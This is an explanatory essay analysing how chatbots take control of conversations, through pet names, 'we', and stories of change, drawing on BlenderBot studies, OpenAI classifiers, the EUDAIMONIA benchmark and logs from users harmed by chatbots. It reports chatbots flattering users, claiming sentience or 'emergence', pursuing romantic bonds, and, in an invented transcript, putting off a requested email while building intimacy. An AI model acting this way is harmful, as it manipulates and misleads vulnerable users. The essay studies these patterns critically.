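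Some students did try to build on earlier conversations. Nine of the 32 opened the second day by referring to the first, with greetings such as "Hi Blender, remember me?", and eight did something similar on the third. The average conversation grew from 30 turns on the first day to 37 on the second and 39 on the third.

BlenderBot repeatedly missed hints that a student wanted to change the subject. It told one student that it liked a certain comedian. The student replied that they didn't like stand-up and, two turns later, that they had no favourite comedian. BlenderBot then recommended the same comedian again. Another student, after several ironic remarks, asked outright to switch subjects. BlenderBot agreed and asked about hobbies, which had already come up.

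In the first case, BlenderBot kept control of the topic because it failed to recognize the user's hint. In Sam's transcript, A3 acknowledges the request with "We'll get there" before putting it off. Neither user managed to redirect the conversation, but BlenderBot's user could try again in plainer words, whereas the request in Sam's transcript was already plain.

The students controlled when a chat ended, because only they could type the command that closed it. In 68 of the 96 conversations they did so without a goodbye. Dombi and colleagues connect the abrupt endings with frustration, and several came right after BlenderBot had contradicted itself or gone off topic. Some students may have seen no need to say goodbye to a program. The researchers did not ask them, but suggest that later studies should. There were 4 longer farewells on the first day, 10 on the second and 9 on the third, so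 some students came to treat the chat more like a meeting with a person.

### Whether a chatbot can be a participant

These analyses apply a method for studying human conversation to exchanges with a program. Martin Porcheron and colleagues, who studied voice assistants in homes, objected to calling such exchanges conversations. They argue that when people talk to each other, the answer helps determine whether something was a question, whereas a voice assistant's designers decide in advance what will count as one. They describe Amazon's Alexa treating an instruction as a question. They say users treat such a reply as faulty output to be fixed, while people talking to each other can accept that a reply has given their words a new meaning.

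Korbut replied with recordings of 100 calls to a municipal call centre in a large Russian city, all made within a few minutes on one day in May 2019. A chatbot with a robotic voice greeted callers, introduced itself as a "virtual operator" and asked for their question. It matched their words against lists of keywords. If it detected no speech for four seconds, it said "Please, don't be silent". It did so in 26% of the calls.

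Callers still treated the exchange with the system as a conversation. After a long pause, one said "hello" twice, as people do when a phone line seems dead. Another asked for a phone number, heard nothing, reworded the inquiry and then simplified it. The system had a fixed waiting time, but in Korbut's reading the caller took its silence to mean that something was wrong with the inquiry. Some callers changed their speed, volume and intonation to make their speech easier for a machine to recognize. Others cut their inquiry down to a single word, as if typing it into a search engine.

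Korbut concludes that an exchange is a conversation if at least one participant can make sense of every turn as part of it and shows this in their own turns. The program only has to follow basic rules, such as letting one party speak at a time. A more recent Finnish study, *chatbot toimijana* (2025) ("the chatbot as an actor"), similarly found that people made a chatbot into a participant through the pronouns they used for it, how they designed their questions, and politeness such as compliments.

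Porcheron and colleagues still have a point that a chatbot's replies aren't evidence of understanding in the same way a person's are. Sam's reply to A2 is evidence of how Sam understood A2, but the chatbot's reply to U3 shows only how U3 fared. That is enough for studying frame control, which depends on which bids succeed. And if authority rests on other people's acceptance, as Stevanovic argues, a user can give it to a program that understands nothing. One-word inquiries like those in the Russian calls also show that a person can treat a chatbot as a participant without treating it as much of a companion.

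### Scale and generality

Conversation analysis improves on counting most clearly with U3 and A3, which had the same direction in the table. Reading them in sequence shows that Sam was asking for something overdue and that the chatbot put it off while appearing to agree. It also shows omissions, such as a missing draft or an unanswered hint, that have no turn to count.

Conversation analysis takes time, and analysts usually examine short stretches of talk. Korbut looked only at how the calls began. The calls, the Danish chats and the BlenderBot conversations involve different tasks and very different systems, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often chatbots lead. A striking extract may also show a rare pattern, and readers can't tell unless the researcher reports how many conversations lacked it. Researchers could turn a finding like the deferral in A3 into a category and count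 it in thousands of logs, but coders would need to agree on which delays serve the request.

A more basic limit is that conversation analysts study what is observable in the talk. *Conversation analysis and power* (Ekström and Stevanovic, 2023) discusses this focus, which makes power hard to study because some power operates out of view. For example, A3 would read the same whether or not a system prompt had told the chatbot to ask about feelings before doing any task.

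## Names, pet names and the word "we"

A bid can be a single name or pronoun, such as "love" or "we" in A3. Researchers can count such words across millions of chats, though the counts are easy to misread.

### Power, solidarity and the first move

Many European languages have two words for "you", such as French *tu* and *vous*. In *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960), Roger Brown and Albert Gilman argued that the choice between them depends on power and solidarity. Power makes the choice one-sided, as when a master says *tu* to a servant and hears *vous* in return. Under the solidarity principle, both people use the same form, so friends exchange *tu* and strangers exchange *vous*. *Who is we?* (Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Bernauer, 2022), a study of pronouns in the German parliament, summarises Brown and Gilman's historical argument that differences in power mainly decided the form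 for a long time and that solidarity later came to matter more.

Modern English has only one "you", so speakers use names to signal much of what other languages signal through the choice of pronoun. Brown and Marguerite Ford studied this use of names in *Address in American English* (1961). Two people may both use first names, or both use a title and surname. The third pattern is non-reciprocal: a manager calls an employee "Karen" and she calls him "Mr Lund". The person who gets the title is usually older or higher in the organisation. Pairs tend to move towards first names as they get to know each other, and the higher-ranking person is usually the first to use one. A trainee who calls the director "Jim" before anyone has suggested it may get a cold look.

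A first name can express either closeness or rank, and how the other party addresses the speaker in return helps show which. Whoever can be the first to use a familiar form without being rebuffed also has some control over the relationship.

Chatbots fit this pattern awkwardly, because they have no rank that would entitle them to go first. In *Making the case for audience design in conversational AI*, Dippold (2022) tested a scripted bot that booked medical appointments. It opened with "Hi Miriam, I'm Asa your virtual receptionist". In the published excerpts, Miriam answers "Hello" and another user, John, types "Schedule", but neither calls the bot Asa. The bot looks like the senior party on Brown and Ford's scheme, but it was evidently copying whatever was in the name field, since it greeted one tester with "Hi Test".

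Pet names are usually more informative than names, since a chatbot wouldn't get "sweetheart" from a name field. But the same pet name can mean different things. In parts of northern England, a bus driver may call any passenger "love". A chatbot like Kuki, whose character comes from Leeds, could do the same without claiming to be close to anyone, though an American user might take it differently.

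### Three measures of address

Brown and Ford's observations suggest three things to record for each kind of address:

First use = the party that first uses the form, and the turn in which it does so

Reciprocity = the lower of the two parties' rates of use ÷ the higher rate

Persistence = the speaker's turns that use the form after the other party declines it ÷ all the speaker's turns after that point

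A party's rate of use is the share of its turns that contain the form. If a chatbot uses a pet name in ten of its twenty turns and the user does so in five of twenty, their rates are 50% and 25%, and reciprocity is 0.5. If the user then writes "please don't call me that" and two of the chatbot's next eight replies contain a pet name, persistence is 25%. Persistence can also be measured for the user, for example after a chatbot asks a user not to call it "wife".

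Analysts should count kinds of address rather than single words. Otherwise a chatbot that switches from "honey" to "darling" after a complaint would score zero for persistence.

The first use of a name, pet name or "we" identifies the bid, and reciprocity measures one kind of uptake, in which the other party repeats the form. Both measures can mislead. If the chatbot remembers earlier chats, the first use in a log may not be the first in the relationship. Reciprocity can be zero even when both parties are happy with the arrangement, as when a grandmother calls a child "poppet" and the child would never say it back.

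Persistence comes closest to measuring frame control, because it shows whether a refusal has any effect. But many users never refuse. Someone who dislikes "sweetie" may just ignore it, which leaves no persistence score to calculate. Counting silence as a refusal would be worse, since many people also say nothing about a name they like.

### Pet names in ChatGPT conversations

The largest study to look for pet names came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automatic classifiers, each a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five broad classifiers look for themes such as loneliness and dependence. The other twenty are narrower and run only if a related broad classifier gives a positive result. Twelve of these cover the user's messages, six cover the assistant's,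 and two cover an exchange between them.

Three of the narrower classifiers concern address or come close to it:

| Classifier | Whose words | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pet Name | assistant's | a pet name such as "honey", "sweetie" or "baby" |
| Affectionate Language | user's | affection or appreciation, such as "You're a great friend" |
| Relationship Title | both | asking for or accepting a title such as girlfriend or husband |

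Phang and colleagues first ran the classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations did. Pet names were much rarer than personal questions from the assistant. The older voice mode, which turned speech into text and back, triggered the classifiers slightly more often than the newer one, which handled audio directly.

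The same project included a 28-day experiment that randomly assigned 981 people to voice or text. The text version's replies triggered the assistant classifiers more often than those of either voice version. Phang and colleagues therefore suggest that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. That would account for much of the gap in ordinary use, even if speaking aloud doesn't make ChatGPT more affectionate.

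Pet names were also more common in heavy users' conversations. The Pet Name classifier fired more than twice as often for "power users", people who had at some point been among the day's top 1,000 by number of voice messages, as for a random sample of voice users. ChatGPT also tended to use pet names and relationship references more often with people who described it in personal terms, such as "friend".

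None of these figures shows who used such language first. Phang and colleagues counted a classifier as active for a conversation if any message or exchange triggered it, and in the main study of ChatGPT traffic they used a single query to cover the whole conversation. The Pet Name result is therefore the same whether the user says "baby" for a week before ChatGPT says it once, or ChatGPT says it first and the user objects.

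Reciprocity can't be measured either, because the affection measure for assistants counts pet names, while the one for users also counts thanks. If ChatGPT writes "sweetie" and the user replies "Thank you for being here", both may fire, although only ChatGPT has used a pet name. The Relationship Title classifier covers both asking for a title and accepting one, so going by its wording, it could fire when a user asks ChatGPT to be a boyfriend and ChatGPT says no.

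Long conversations cause a further problem, since each extra message is another chance for a false alarm. Phang and colleagues tested an adjusted score, which is the chance that *K* messages drawn at random from a conversation of *N* include at least one of the *m* that set off the classifier:

Adjusted score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) ÷ C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. With *K* set at 10, one pet name in forty messages would score 25% instead of 100%. In the experiment, the heaviest users scored relatively lower after this correction, but the overall pattern was similar. The correction makes the totals fairer, but it still counts a pet name in the first reply the same as one in the last.

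For Sam's conversation, the classifiers would probably record a pet name ("love") and trust in the chatbot's support, since "You get me" is close to "You understand me", one of the examples for the trust category. They would not record that "love" came first.

The data are also two years old, and OpenAI has replaced the models used in them several times. The finding that a small share of users accounts for most of the affection may well still hold, but the rates are a poor guide to any current chatbot.

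### What "we" can refer to

Pet names are easy to recognize, but "we" is harder to interpret because the word looks the same whoever it refers to. Rehbein and colleagues start from a standard distinction in linguistics. An inclusive "we" refers to the speaker and the addressee, and sometimes other people. An exclusive "we" leaves out the addressee, as when a company's chatbot writes "We've changed our prices".

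For chatbots, the inclusive uses of "we" need to be divided further, because they imply very different things about the relationship. There is also a directive "we" that means "you". Rehbein and colleagues give the example of a doctor asking, "How are we feeling today?"

| Use of "we" | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Joint task | "We could open with the deadline." | It refers to work the user asked for. |
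| Shared history | "We covered that yesterday." | The event is in the log. |
| Couple or team | "We're good for each other." | It claims a bond that would outlast the task. |
| Membership of humanity | "We all need sleep." | "Humans, including me" could replace "we". |
| Directive | "Shall we take our tablets?" | Only the user would do it. |

Only the third use directly claims a bond with the user, but the others can prepare for it. After a month of saying "we" about equations, a tutor can more easily say "we make a good team." The directive "we" also presents an instruction as a joint decision, which makes it harder to refuse without seeming to leave the group.

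Rehbein and colleagues had two computational linguists sort 1,163 uses of the German *wir* ("we") and its related forms by whom they referred to, using nine groups such as the country, the government and the speaker's party. Overall agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but it varied a lot between groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement was 92 for the country and 91 for a party, but 65 for generic uses and 59 for particular individuals. That last group is the closest to "you and I", though it contained only 20 cases.

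Some of the ambiguity is useful to the speaker. A politician can say "we" and let each listener decide who is included. A chatbot's "we" can work the same way, whether or not anyone designed it to. A user thinking about a spreadsheet can take "We'll sort this out" as a modest offer of help, while a user thinking about a divorce can take it as a promise of company. The linguists had to choose one label for each pronoun. For chat logs, it would be better to let coders choose two labels and to report how often they do so.

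Joanne Scheibman's study of American conversation, cited by Rehbein and colleagues, suggests that tense and modal verbs ("can", "should") can help separate the uses of "we". In a chat, "we'll" might refer more often to a task and "we've" to a shared past.

### The one "we" that EUDAIMONIA counts

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models for social behaviour that might encourage unhealthy attachment. The test has 969 opening messages, of which 322 are real messages that people sent to ChatGPT and 647 are language models' rewrites of real ones. Each model replies to each message, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges the reply against rules for that message. The rules cover nine kinds of behaviour, including flattery, claims to have emotions, and "human pronouns".

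The rule on "we" covers only wording that counts the chatbot as human, such as "we humans" or "our emotions". The judge is instructed to treat "we can work on this together" as normal language for a task, and "as we discussed" is also exempt. The rule doesn't apply when the user has asked the chatbot to play a human.

The definition is narrow because the rule belongs to a principle that chatbots should be open about not being human. A chatbot that writes "as parents, we worry" gives a false impression of what it is, while one that writes "let's figure this out" does not. The narrow definition also makes the rule easier to apply. In a check of 20 replies, pairs of human annotators agreed on 95%, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the annotators 87.5% of the time. Agreement was lower for flattery, where Claude agreed with people only 70% of the time.

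How often the models broke the human-pronoun rule depended heavily on the topic of the user's message. When the message was about parenting, they broke it in 92% of checks on average. This figure doesn't measure how often chatbots talk like this in general, because there were few parenting messages and Huang and colleagues applied a rule to a message only if a reply to it had already broken that rule while they were building the test.

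The "we" in "We all need sleep" is close to the least useful kind to count when measuring frame control, because it implies something about what the chatbot is but hardly anything about its relationship with this user. "We've been through so much" is mainly about the relationship, and the human-pronoun rule would allow it as a reference to shared history.

Another rubric fills part of the gap by listing pet names and the phrase "our relationship" as signs of romantic bonding. "We're meant for each other" would probably fail it, but "we make a great team" could pass both rubrics. So could "Shall we leave your sister's message for tomorrow?", which uses a directive "we" to give advice about the user's family.

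EUDAIMONIA also shares the main limitation of the ChatGPT classifiers. Most of its tests cover a single reply to a single message, so no one has had the chance to decline anything. Huang and colleagues added 229 conversations of two to five turns, but a model fails a check if any of its replies breaks the rule, so the result again doesn't show the order of events. The earlier replies in those conversations came from ChatGPT, so the tested model was continuing a relationship that another model had begun.

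The best model on the test broke 27.2% of all checks in April 2026, and by September the best broke 13.8%. Companies can evidently change how their chatbots present themselves within a few months, which is another reason not to apply pet-name rates from 2024 to today's models.

### "We" as a sign of status

Other researchers count how often people say "we" without considering what it refers to. Kacewicz and colleagues (2014) found that leaders said "we" more than other members of their groups, who said "I" more. If the same pattern held in conversations with chatbots, counting the pronouns in a log would give a quick estimate of who was in charge.

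*Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?* (Deng and Mihalcea, 2025) repeated one of the human set-ups with language models in place of people. The agents were divided into 41 groups of four, each with a randomly chosen leader. They ranked some items alone, then discussed the ranking for three rounds, speaking in a fixed order. For each pronoun, the researchers subtracted the leaders' rate from the average rate of the other agents. The result matched the human pattern if it was positive for "I" and negative for "we", meaning that leaders said "I" less often and "we" more often than the others.

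They tried 14 models with four prompts for giving an agent a character, or 56 combinations. Four combinations reproduced the human pattern for "I" and four others reproduced it for "we", but none reproduced both. The Llama models showed the reverse of the human pattern for "I" with every prompt. Having GPT-4o reflect and plan before speaking didn't help, and neither did explicitly telling agents to use certain pronouns more.

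Some of the models could describe the pattern but did not follow it. The largest Qwen model answered correctly all six times it was asked, in different wordings, whether leaders or subordinates say "I" more, but it never showed the pattern when acting as an agent.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may mimic people better. They were also talking to each other rather than to people. Still, the result weakens the case for inferring a chatbot's status from its pronouns. The human finding describes a statistical tendency of people in groups, and a chatbot's "we" may come from its training in polite phrasing.

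The user's half of the conversation isn't much easier to interpret. People normally ask for help with phrases like "I need" and "my boss", so their pronouns will make them look low in status even when they are giving orders. The use of "we" depends on which side people are on as well as on rank. Rehbein and colleagues describe Isabel Íñigo-Mora's study of question time in the British parliament, in which opposition members never used an inclusive "we" when speaking to the government. Three quarters of the inclusive uses were in exchanges between the government and its own supporters.

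### Two chatbots in Afghanistan

*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) compared how two chatbots used pronouns in a trial with 60 Afghan women. Twenty women talked in English for an hour with plain GPT-4, 20 talked with a "supportive listener" (GPT-4 instructed to be empathetic and avoid pushy questions), and the other 20 were on a waiting list. A program then measured how often each chatbot used certain words.

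| Measure | Plain GPT-4 | Supportive listener |
|---|---|---|
| "I", share of words | 0.56% | 0.72% |
| "We", share of words | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| "You", share of words | 4.36% | 5.78% |
| Rated empathic response (−24 to 24) | 7.4 | 12.0 |

The chatbot that the women rated as more responsive said "we" half as often and "you" more often, the opposite of what would be expected if "we" signaled closeness. One of its replies, to a woman who felt depressed, included "I'm here to keep you company", which is a clear bid for a supportive relationship without the word "we".

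The evidence for the difference in "we" is fairly weak. Its p-value was 0.029, which could easily be luck given that it was one of eleven comparisons of the chatbots' language. Sahab and colleagues also didn't separate the types of "we". Plain GPT-4 may have been offering to work on a problem together, or talking about what "we" as a society should do. It is less likely to have been referring to shared history, because neither chatbot could remember earlier messages in its session.

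The women's own language did not differ significantly between the two groups, so there is no sign that people say "we" more when a chatbot does. But with twenty people in each group, only a large effect would have shown up.

### Address and "we" in Sam's conversation

The chatbot in the invented transcript says "we" in every turn:

| Turn | Address | "We" | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | "Sam" | "We'll get through this together." | joint task or team |
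| A2 | none | "Shall we slow down before the email?" | directive |
| A3 | "love" | "We'll get there" | joint task |
| A4 | none | "Look how far we've come." | shared history or team |

In A1, the use depends on what "this" means. If it is the email, the chatbot is offering to help with a task, but if it is the rough day, the chatbot is offering to go through it with Sam. Two coders could reasonably disagree, and Sam may not have noticed the ambiguity.

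A2 is mostly directive because, although both parties would slow down, only Sam has an email to send. A3 appears to describe a joint task, since "there" is presumably the finished email. But the chatbot could have written a draft on its own at that moment. By saying "we", it presents its own undone work as a goal they share.

In A4, "how far we've come" makes more sense as a claim to be a team than as a reference to shared history. A coder who relied on tense would choose shared history, but the log contains a moved deadline, some sympathy and no email, so the phrase has very little to refer to.

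Measured by first use, the chatbot leads on the first name, the pet name and "we". Reciprocity is zero for all three because Sam never uses a name for the chatbot, a pet name or "we". Persistence can't be calculated for the pet name "love" because Sam doesn't object to it.

Sam arguably declines the chatbot's "we". Asked "Shall we slow down?", Sam answers, "I guess. I just need the email," replacing "we" with "I" twice. If that counts as declining, the chatbot's persistence is 100%, because both of its remaining turns use "we". But English speakers often switch to "I" simply because they are talking about themselves, so one turn is not enough evidence for this reading.

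Zero reciprocity also doesn't mean that the chatbot's bids failed. Sam accepts the closeness by saying "You get me", without repeating any of the chatbot's words. An analyst who searched only for pet names and "we" would find nothing in Sam's half and might conclude that Sam had kept a distance.

The transcript is also exaggerated. Four of the chatbot's 44 words (9%) are "we" or contain it, about 45 times the rate for plain GPT-4 in the Afghan trial. Six of Sam's 29 words are "I", "me" or "my", compared with two of the chatbot's 44. By the human status pattern, the chatbot is the leader. This agrees with the earlier reading of the conversation, but partly by coincidence, since anyone asking for help with an email to "my boss" would produce similar numbers.

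### A pet name the user requested

Suppose a user writes "Call me darling, it cheers me up", and then asks for a soup recipe. The chatbot replies "Of course, darling. We can start with the onions." It keeps saying "darling" for weeks, and the user never says it back.

The user decided what the chatbot should say by asking to be called "darling". Measures that ignore this request give the wrong result. The chatbot said "darling" first and the user never said it back, so first use seems to favour the chatbot, reciprocity is zero, and under Brown and Ford's scheme the exchange counts as one-sided familiarity from a superior. The fix is to code the request as the bid and the first "darling" as uptake, so that first use belongs to whoever introduced the form, whether by using it or by asking for it.

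The two automatic tests would treat the case differently. The Pet Name classifier is instructed to ignore stories the user wants written, but it has no exception for a pet name the user asked for, so it would flag the name every time. EUDAIMONIA's romantic-bonding rubric exempts romantic role-play and companion characters the user requested. A judge might extend this exemption to "darling" and then also excuse things the user never requested.

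The word "we" shows why such a broad exemption is risky. In "We can start with the onions", it refers only to making soup. If the chatbot writes "We don't need anyone else, darling" a month later, the user has asked only to be called "darling". Permission for a pet name doesn't cover a claim to be a couple, so the first use of each counts separately. The same applies to "my darling wife", which adds a title to the pet name the user chose.

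Persistence does best on this test. If the user writes "No more darling, please, my son reads these" and the chatbot stops, the user controlled the pet name throughout. If "darling" comes back three replies later, the user's original request to be called that no longer explains it.

The request may also be missing from the transcript. ChatGPT lets people save custom instructions for later chats, and someone could use them to ask to be called "darling". Among heavy voice users, Phang and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how often the classifiers fired between people with and without custom instructions, so saved requests are less likely to explain most of the affection in their data. But many people use custom instructions to say that they are vegetarian or prefer short answers, and those who asked for pet names could easily be too few to affect the comparison.

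## Stories of change told during the conversation

A transformation narrative is a story, told during the conversation, in which the user, the chatbot or their relationship is changing into something new. In A4, "Look how far we've come" not only uses "we" but also tells a story in which Sam and the chatbot have grown closer. This bid covers more than a pet name does because it also applies to the past. If Sam accepts it, the request for an email becomes the start of a friendship.

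### Who changes in the story

The story in A2 is about the user changing ("You're becoming someone who stands up for herself"), and the one in A4 is about the relationship changing. Sam's transcript contains no claim that the chatbot is changing, but real logs contain many. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes a chatbot that wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." One message can also contain two stories. "You birthed the age of conscious emergence", from the same collection, presents the user as a historic figure and the chatbot as a conscious being.

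Praise alone doesn't qualify. "You're brave" describes Sam, while "you're braver than you were on Monday" says that Sam has changed.

Users can check some of these stories more easily than others. Sam knows better than any chatbot whether Sam is becoming more assertive, and anyone can check a claim about "how far we've come" against the log. But a user has no good way to test whether a chatbot has "emerged", and may end up relying on what the chatbot writes about itself.

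### How a restatement adds meaning

Many of these stories start from something the user said. Conversation analysts call a turn a formulation when it sums up what another person has just said (a gist formulation) or draws out what it implies (an upshot formulation). *Formulation* (Kurhila and Radice, 2023) traces this definition to a 1979 paper by Heritage and Watson. In both kinds, the speaker deletes some of the original, selects a part to keep and transforms it.

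In one of the 1979 examples, an interviewer talks to the "Slimmer of the Year". The winner describes living inside a protective shell, looking "a matronly fifty" at college, and a lonely weekend that almost ended in the river. The interviewer replies, "You really were prepared to commit suicide because you were a big fatty." This reply deletes most of the account, selects the worst moment, and says bluntly what the winner had only hinted at. The winner answers "Yes" and carries on.

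People usually treat a formulation as something to agree with, though they can resist it. *Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy* (Antaki, Barnes and Leudar, 2005) reprints a 1979 exchange in which an interviewer concludes that the other speaker might take legal action against unions again. The reply begins, "Not necessarily against unions".

In one of Antaki and colleagues' recordings, a client wants more freedom to go sailing, go walking and meet people. The therapist begins a summary with "what you're saying is that when you get your life sorted out" and goes on to say that he wants to fill the day with things he loves doing. After half a second the client quietly says yes. In the extract, he had not said that his life needed sorting out. The therapist added that, which turned a list of pastimes into a story with a before and an after. Antaki and colleagues hold that if a client accepts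 such a summary, the therapist has transformed his experience, but a quiet "yes" after a pause seems weak evidence for that.

*Reformulating and Mirroring in Psychotherapy* separates formulations, which keep the speaker's point, from reinterpretations, which bring in the second speaker's own perspective. The line is hard to draw, because even a plain summary transforms something. It may be easier to measure how much a restatement adds, and then what the other party does with the story:

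Added share = claims in a restatement that the other party had not made ÷ all claims in the restatement

Story uptake = stories of change that the other party confirms or builds on ÷ stories of change that the other party had a chance to answer

The therapist's summary contains roughly two claims, one about sorting out a life and one about filling the days with things the client loves. The client had said something close to the second, so the added share is 50%. Another coder might count three claims, so researchers would need to check that coders agree before relying on this measure.

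Added share also doesn't measure which of the user's claims the chatbot repeats and which it leaves out. Suppose a user mentions eight pleasant visits to a sister and two quarrels, and the chatbot sums up, "You quarrelled in May and again in June." The added share is zero because every claim is the user's own, but the summary suggests that the sisters are drifting apart.

### From U3 to A4

In U3, Sam writes, "I guess. I just need the email." Three turns later, the chatbot is looking back on a shared journey.

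The travel metaphor starts in A3 with "We'll get there", where "there" still means the finished email. Sam then writes "You get me", which describes a moment of being understood. In A4, the chatbot accepts this ("I do") and sums up the whole conversation as progress. In Heritage and Watson's terms, the summary deletes the email, selects the closeness, and transforms a remark about the chatbot into a joint achievement. The destination has changed from the email to a relationship, and the change is easy to miss because both replies use the image of travel.

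A4 contains about two claims, that there has been progress and that the two of them made it together. Sam had said neither, so the added share is 100%. The story in A2 also scores 100%, unless a coder decides that wanting to write to a boss who keeps moving deadlines already implies standing up to her.

Story uptake is less clear. Only the story in A2 got a reply, the ambiguous "I guess", so uptake is either 0% or 100%, depending on how the coder reads it. The frame had still shifted by U4, so the request to say how it felt probably did more to shift it than the story did. A4 mostly describes the shift after it has happened. If Sam replied "We do make a good team", the story in A4 would have helped to keep the new frame in place, but by replying "Where's my email?" Sam would reject it.

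### Chat logs from 19 users who reported harm

Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports such users. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Around half of the users came to believe in pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, around half discussed whether the AI was sentient, and one died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

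The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparison group, so their rates describe only these 19 cases. We can't tell from them how often chatbots talk like this in general, or whether the same patterns are as common in harmless chats.

After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 53 codes and refined them to 28, some for users' messages and some for chatbots'. They could not feasibly label everything by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, given the three messages before it. For most codes, 7 or more counted as a match. The team then labelled 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code, with three people judging each message. The people agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.61 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and Gemini's agreement with the majority was 0.57.

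The codes vary widely around these averages. The table shows the codes closest to each kind of story and how many of Gemini's matches were confirmed by a majority of the human judges.

| Subject of the story | Nearest code for chatbot messages | Average rate | Matches that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | grand significance of the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot | claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
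| Chatbot, user or both | awakening, emergence and similar themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Relationship | non-romantic bond with the user | 10.8% | 1 of 6 |
| None (plain restatement) | reflective summary | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |

Each rate is the average of the 19 users' individual rates, which is sensible because two users account for nearly half of all the messages.

The figures for sentience and awakening look fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance is probably much too high. Human judges confirmed only 4 of 13 matches, and if that proportion held across all the logs, the true rate would be about 12%. However, thirteen messages are too few for a firm correction, and the judges hardly agreed on this code (kappa 0.17). They agreed well on reflective summaries, but Moore and colleagues suspect that Gemini may have been right in at least one disputed case.

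The reflective-summary code excludes restatements that add new content. One of its negative examples is "It sounds like an incredibly painful and unfair experience", which is close to "That hurts" in A2. So the 36.3% covers the restatements that matter least for frame control. Moore and colleagues describe the more important pattern, in which a chatbot rephrases what the user said, extends it, and then tells the user it has grand implications. But they don't give a rate for that sequence.

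None of the codes requires a change, either. A chatbot's "I love you" counts as a claim of sentience even if the chatbot has said it every day for a year. The codes mark the elements of transformation narratives, but someone would still have to check how often those elements form a story.

### Why long conversations contain more of this

Moore and colleagues also asked whether certain messages go with longer conversations. For each code they fitted this regression:

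log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the number of messages remaining after a message with the code, divided by the number remaining after a message without it at the same relative position. This ratio was above two for romantic interest from either side. For claims of sentience, the paper says "more than 50% as long", which presumably means more than 50% longer, since it lists this code among those with the largest positive effects.

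The regression shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations. At a given relative position, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. For example, at the halfway point, 50 messages remain in a 100-message conversation and 500 in a 1,000-message one. Romantic messages would therefore be associated with more remaining messages even if romance only came up after people had been chatting for hours. The regression doesn't support the statement in the paper's conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". The abstract more carefully suggests that these topics "could promote or result from" heavy use.

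### What follows a romantic message

A second analysis looks at order. Moore and colleagues took every user message that expressed romantic interest and checked whether the chatbot expressed it at least once in the next three messages. They compared the result with a baseline, the chance of finding such a message in any three:

Baseline = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

Here *p* is the overall share of chatbot messages that express romantic interest. They also added two imaginary trials at the baseline rate, which steadies the estimates for rare codes and hardly affects common ones. They report that after a user's romantic message, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

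A caption in the first paper calls the 7.4 an odds ratio, and it can't be a ratio of probabilities. Counts in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) put the number of chatbot messages in the same logs at about 209,500. Of these, 45,086 expressed romantic interest, so *p* is about 21.5% and the baseline is about 52%. A probability 7.4 times the baseline would be more than 100%. With an odds ratio of 7.4, the odds rise from about 1.1 to 1 to about 7.9 to 1, so the probability rises from 52% to about 89%, which is a big increase but less than double.

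Even a high odds ratio doesn't show that the chatbot was responding to the user. Suppose a quarter of all chatbot messages come from romantic logs, where 60% of the chatbot's messages are romantic and these are scattered at random. The other logs contain no romance from either side. Overall, *p* is 15% and the baseline is 39%. But a user's romantic message can only occur in a romantic log, where two of the next three messages come from the chatbot. The chance that at least one of those two is romantic is 84%. The odds ratio is therefore above 8, even though neither side is reacting to the other.

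The real logs are uneven in a similar way. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of messages for the average user but in 21.5% of all messages, so these messages were concentrated in the longer logs. Comparing each log with its own baseline would help account for this.

A heatmap in the appendix covers every pair of codes in both directions, including users' romantic messages after a chatbot's. But it shows the strength of each link only as a colour, and the text gives no number for that direction. Even a number wouldn't show who leads, because if two parties exchange "I love you" all evening, nearly every declaration both follows one and precedes one.

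The paper also gives inconsistent counts of users who expressed romantic interest, 19 of 19 in one place and 15 of 19 in another. Its frequency table supports 15, counting users with at least five matching messages. The other four users may have had one to four such messages, but people rejected 3 of the 12 matches they checked for this code, so a few matches in a long log are weak evidence. By the same threshold, chatbots expressed romantic interest in 14 of the logs.

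Finding the first romantic message in each log and recording who wrote it would be more informative. Judging by the paper's short case summaries, who wrote it would vary and would sometimes be hard to determine. One user was writing a screenplay, became attached to a character, had the chatbot play that character, and fell in love after it produced love letters. Another asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, pasted it into many new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". In each new conversation, the chatbot may appear to mention awakening first unless the analyst counts the pasted text as the user's bid.

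Some refusals are missing from the logs. ChatGPT saves a conversation as a tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for another reply, and Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch to keep. If a user disliked "This is emergence" and asked for a different reply, the data would not show that the user had rejected the story.

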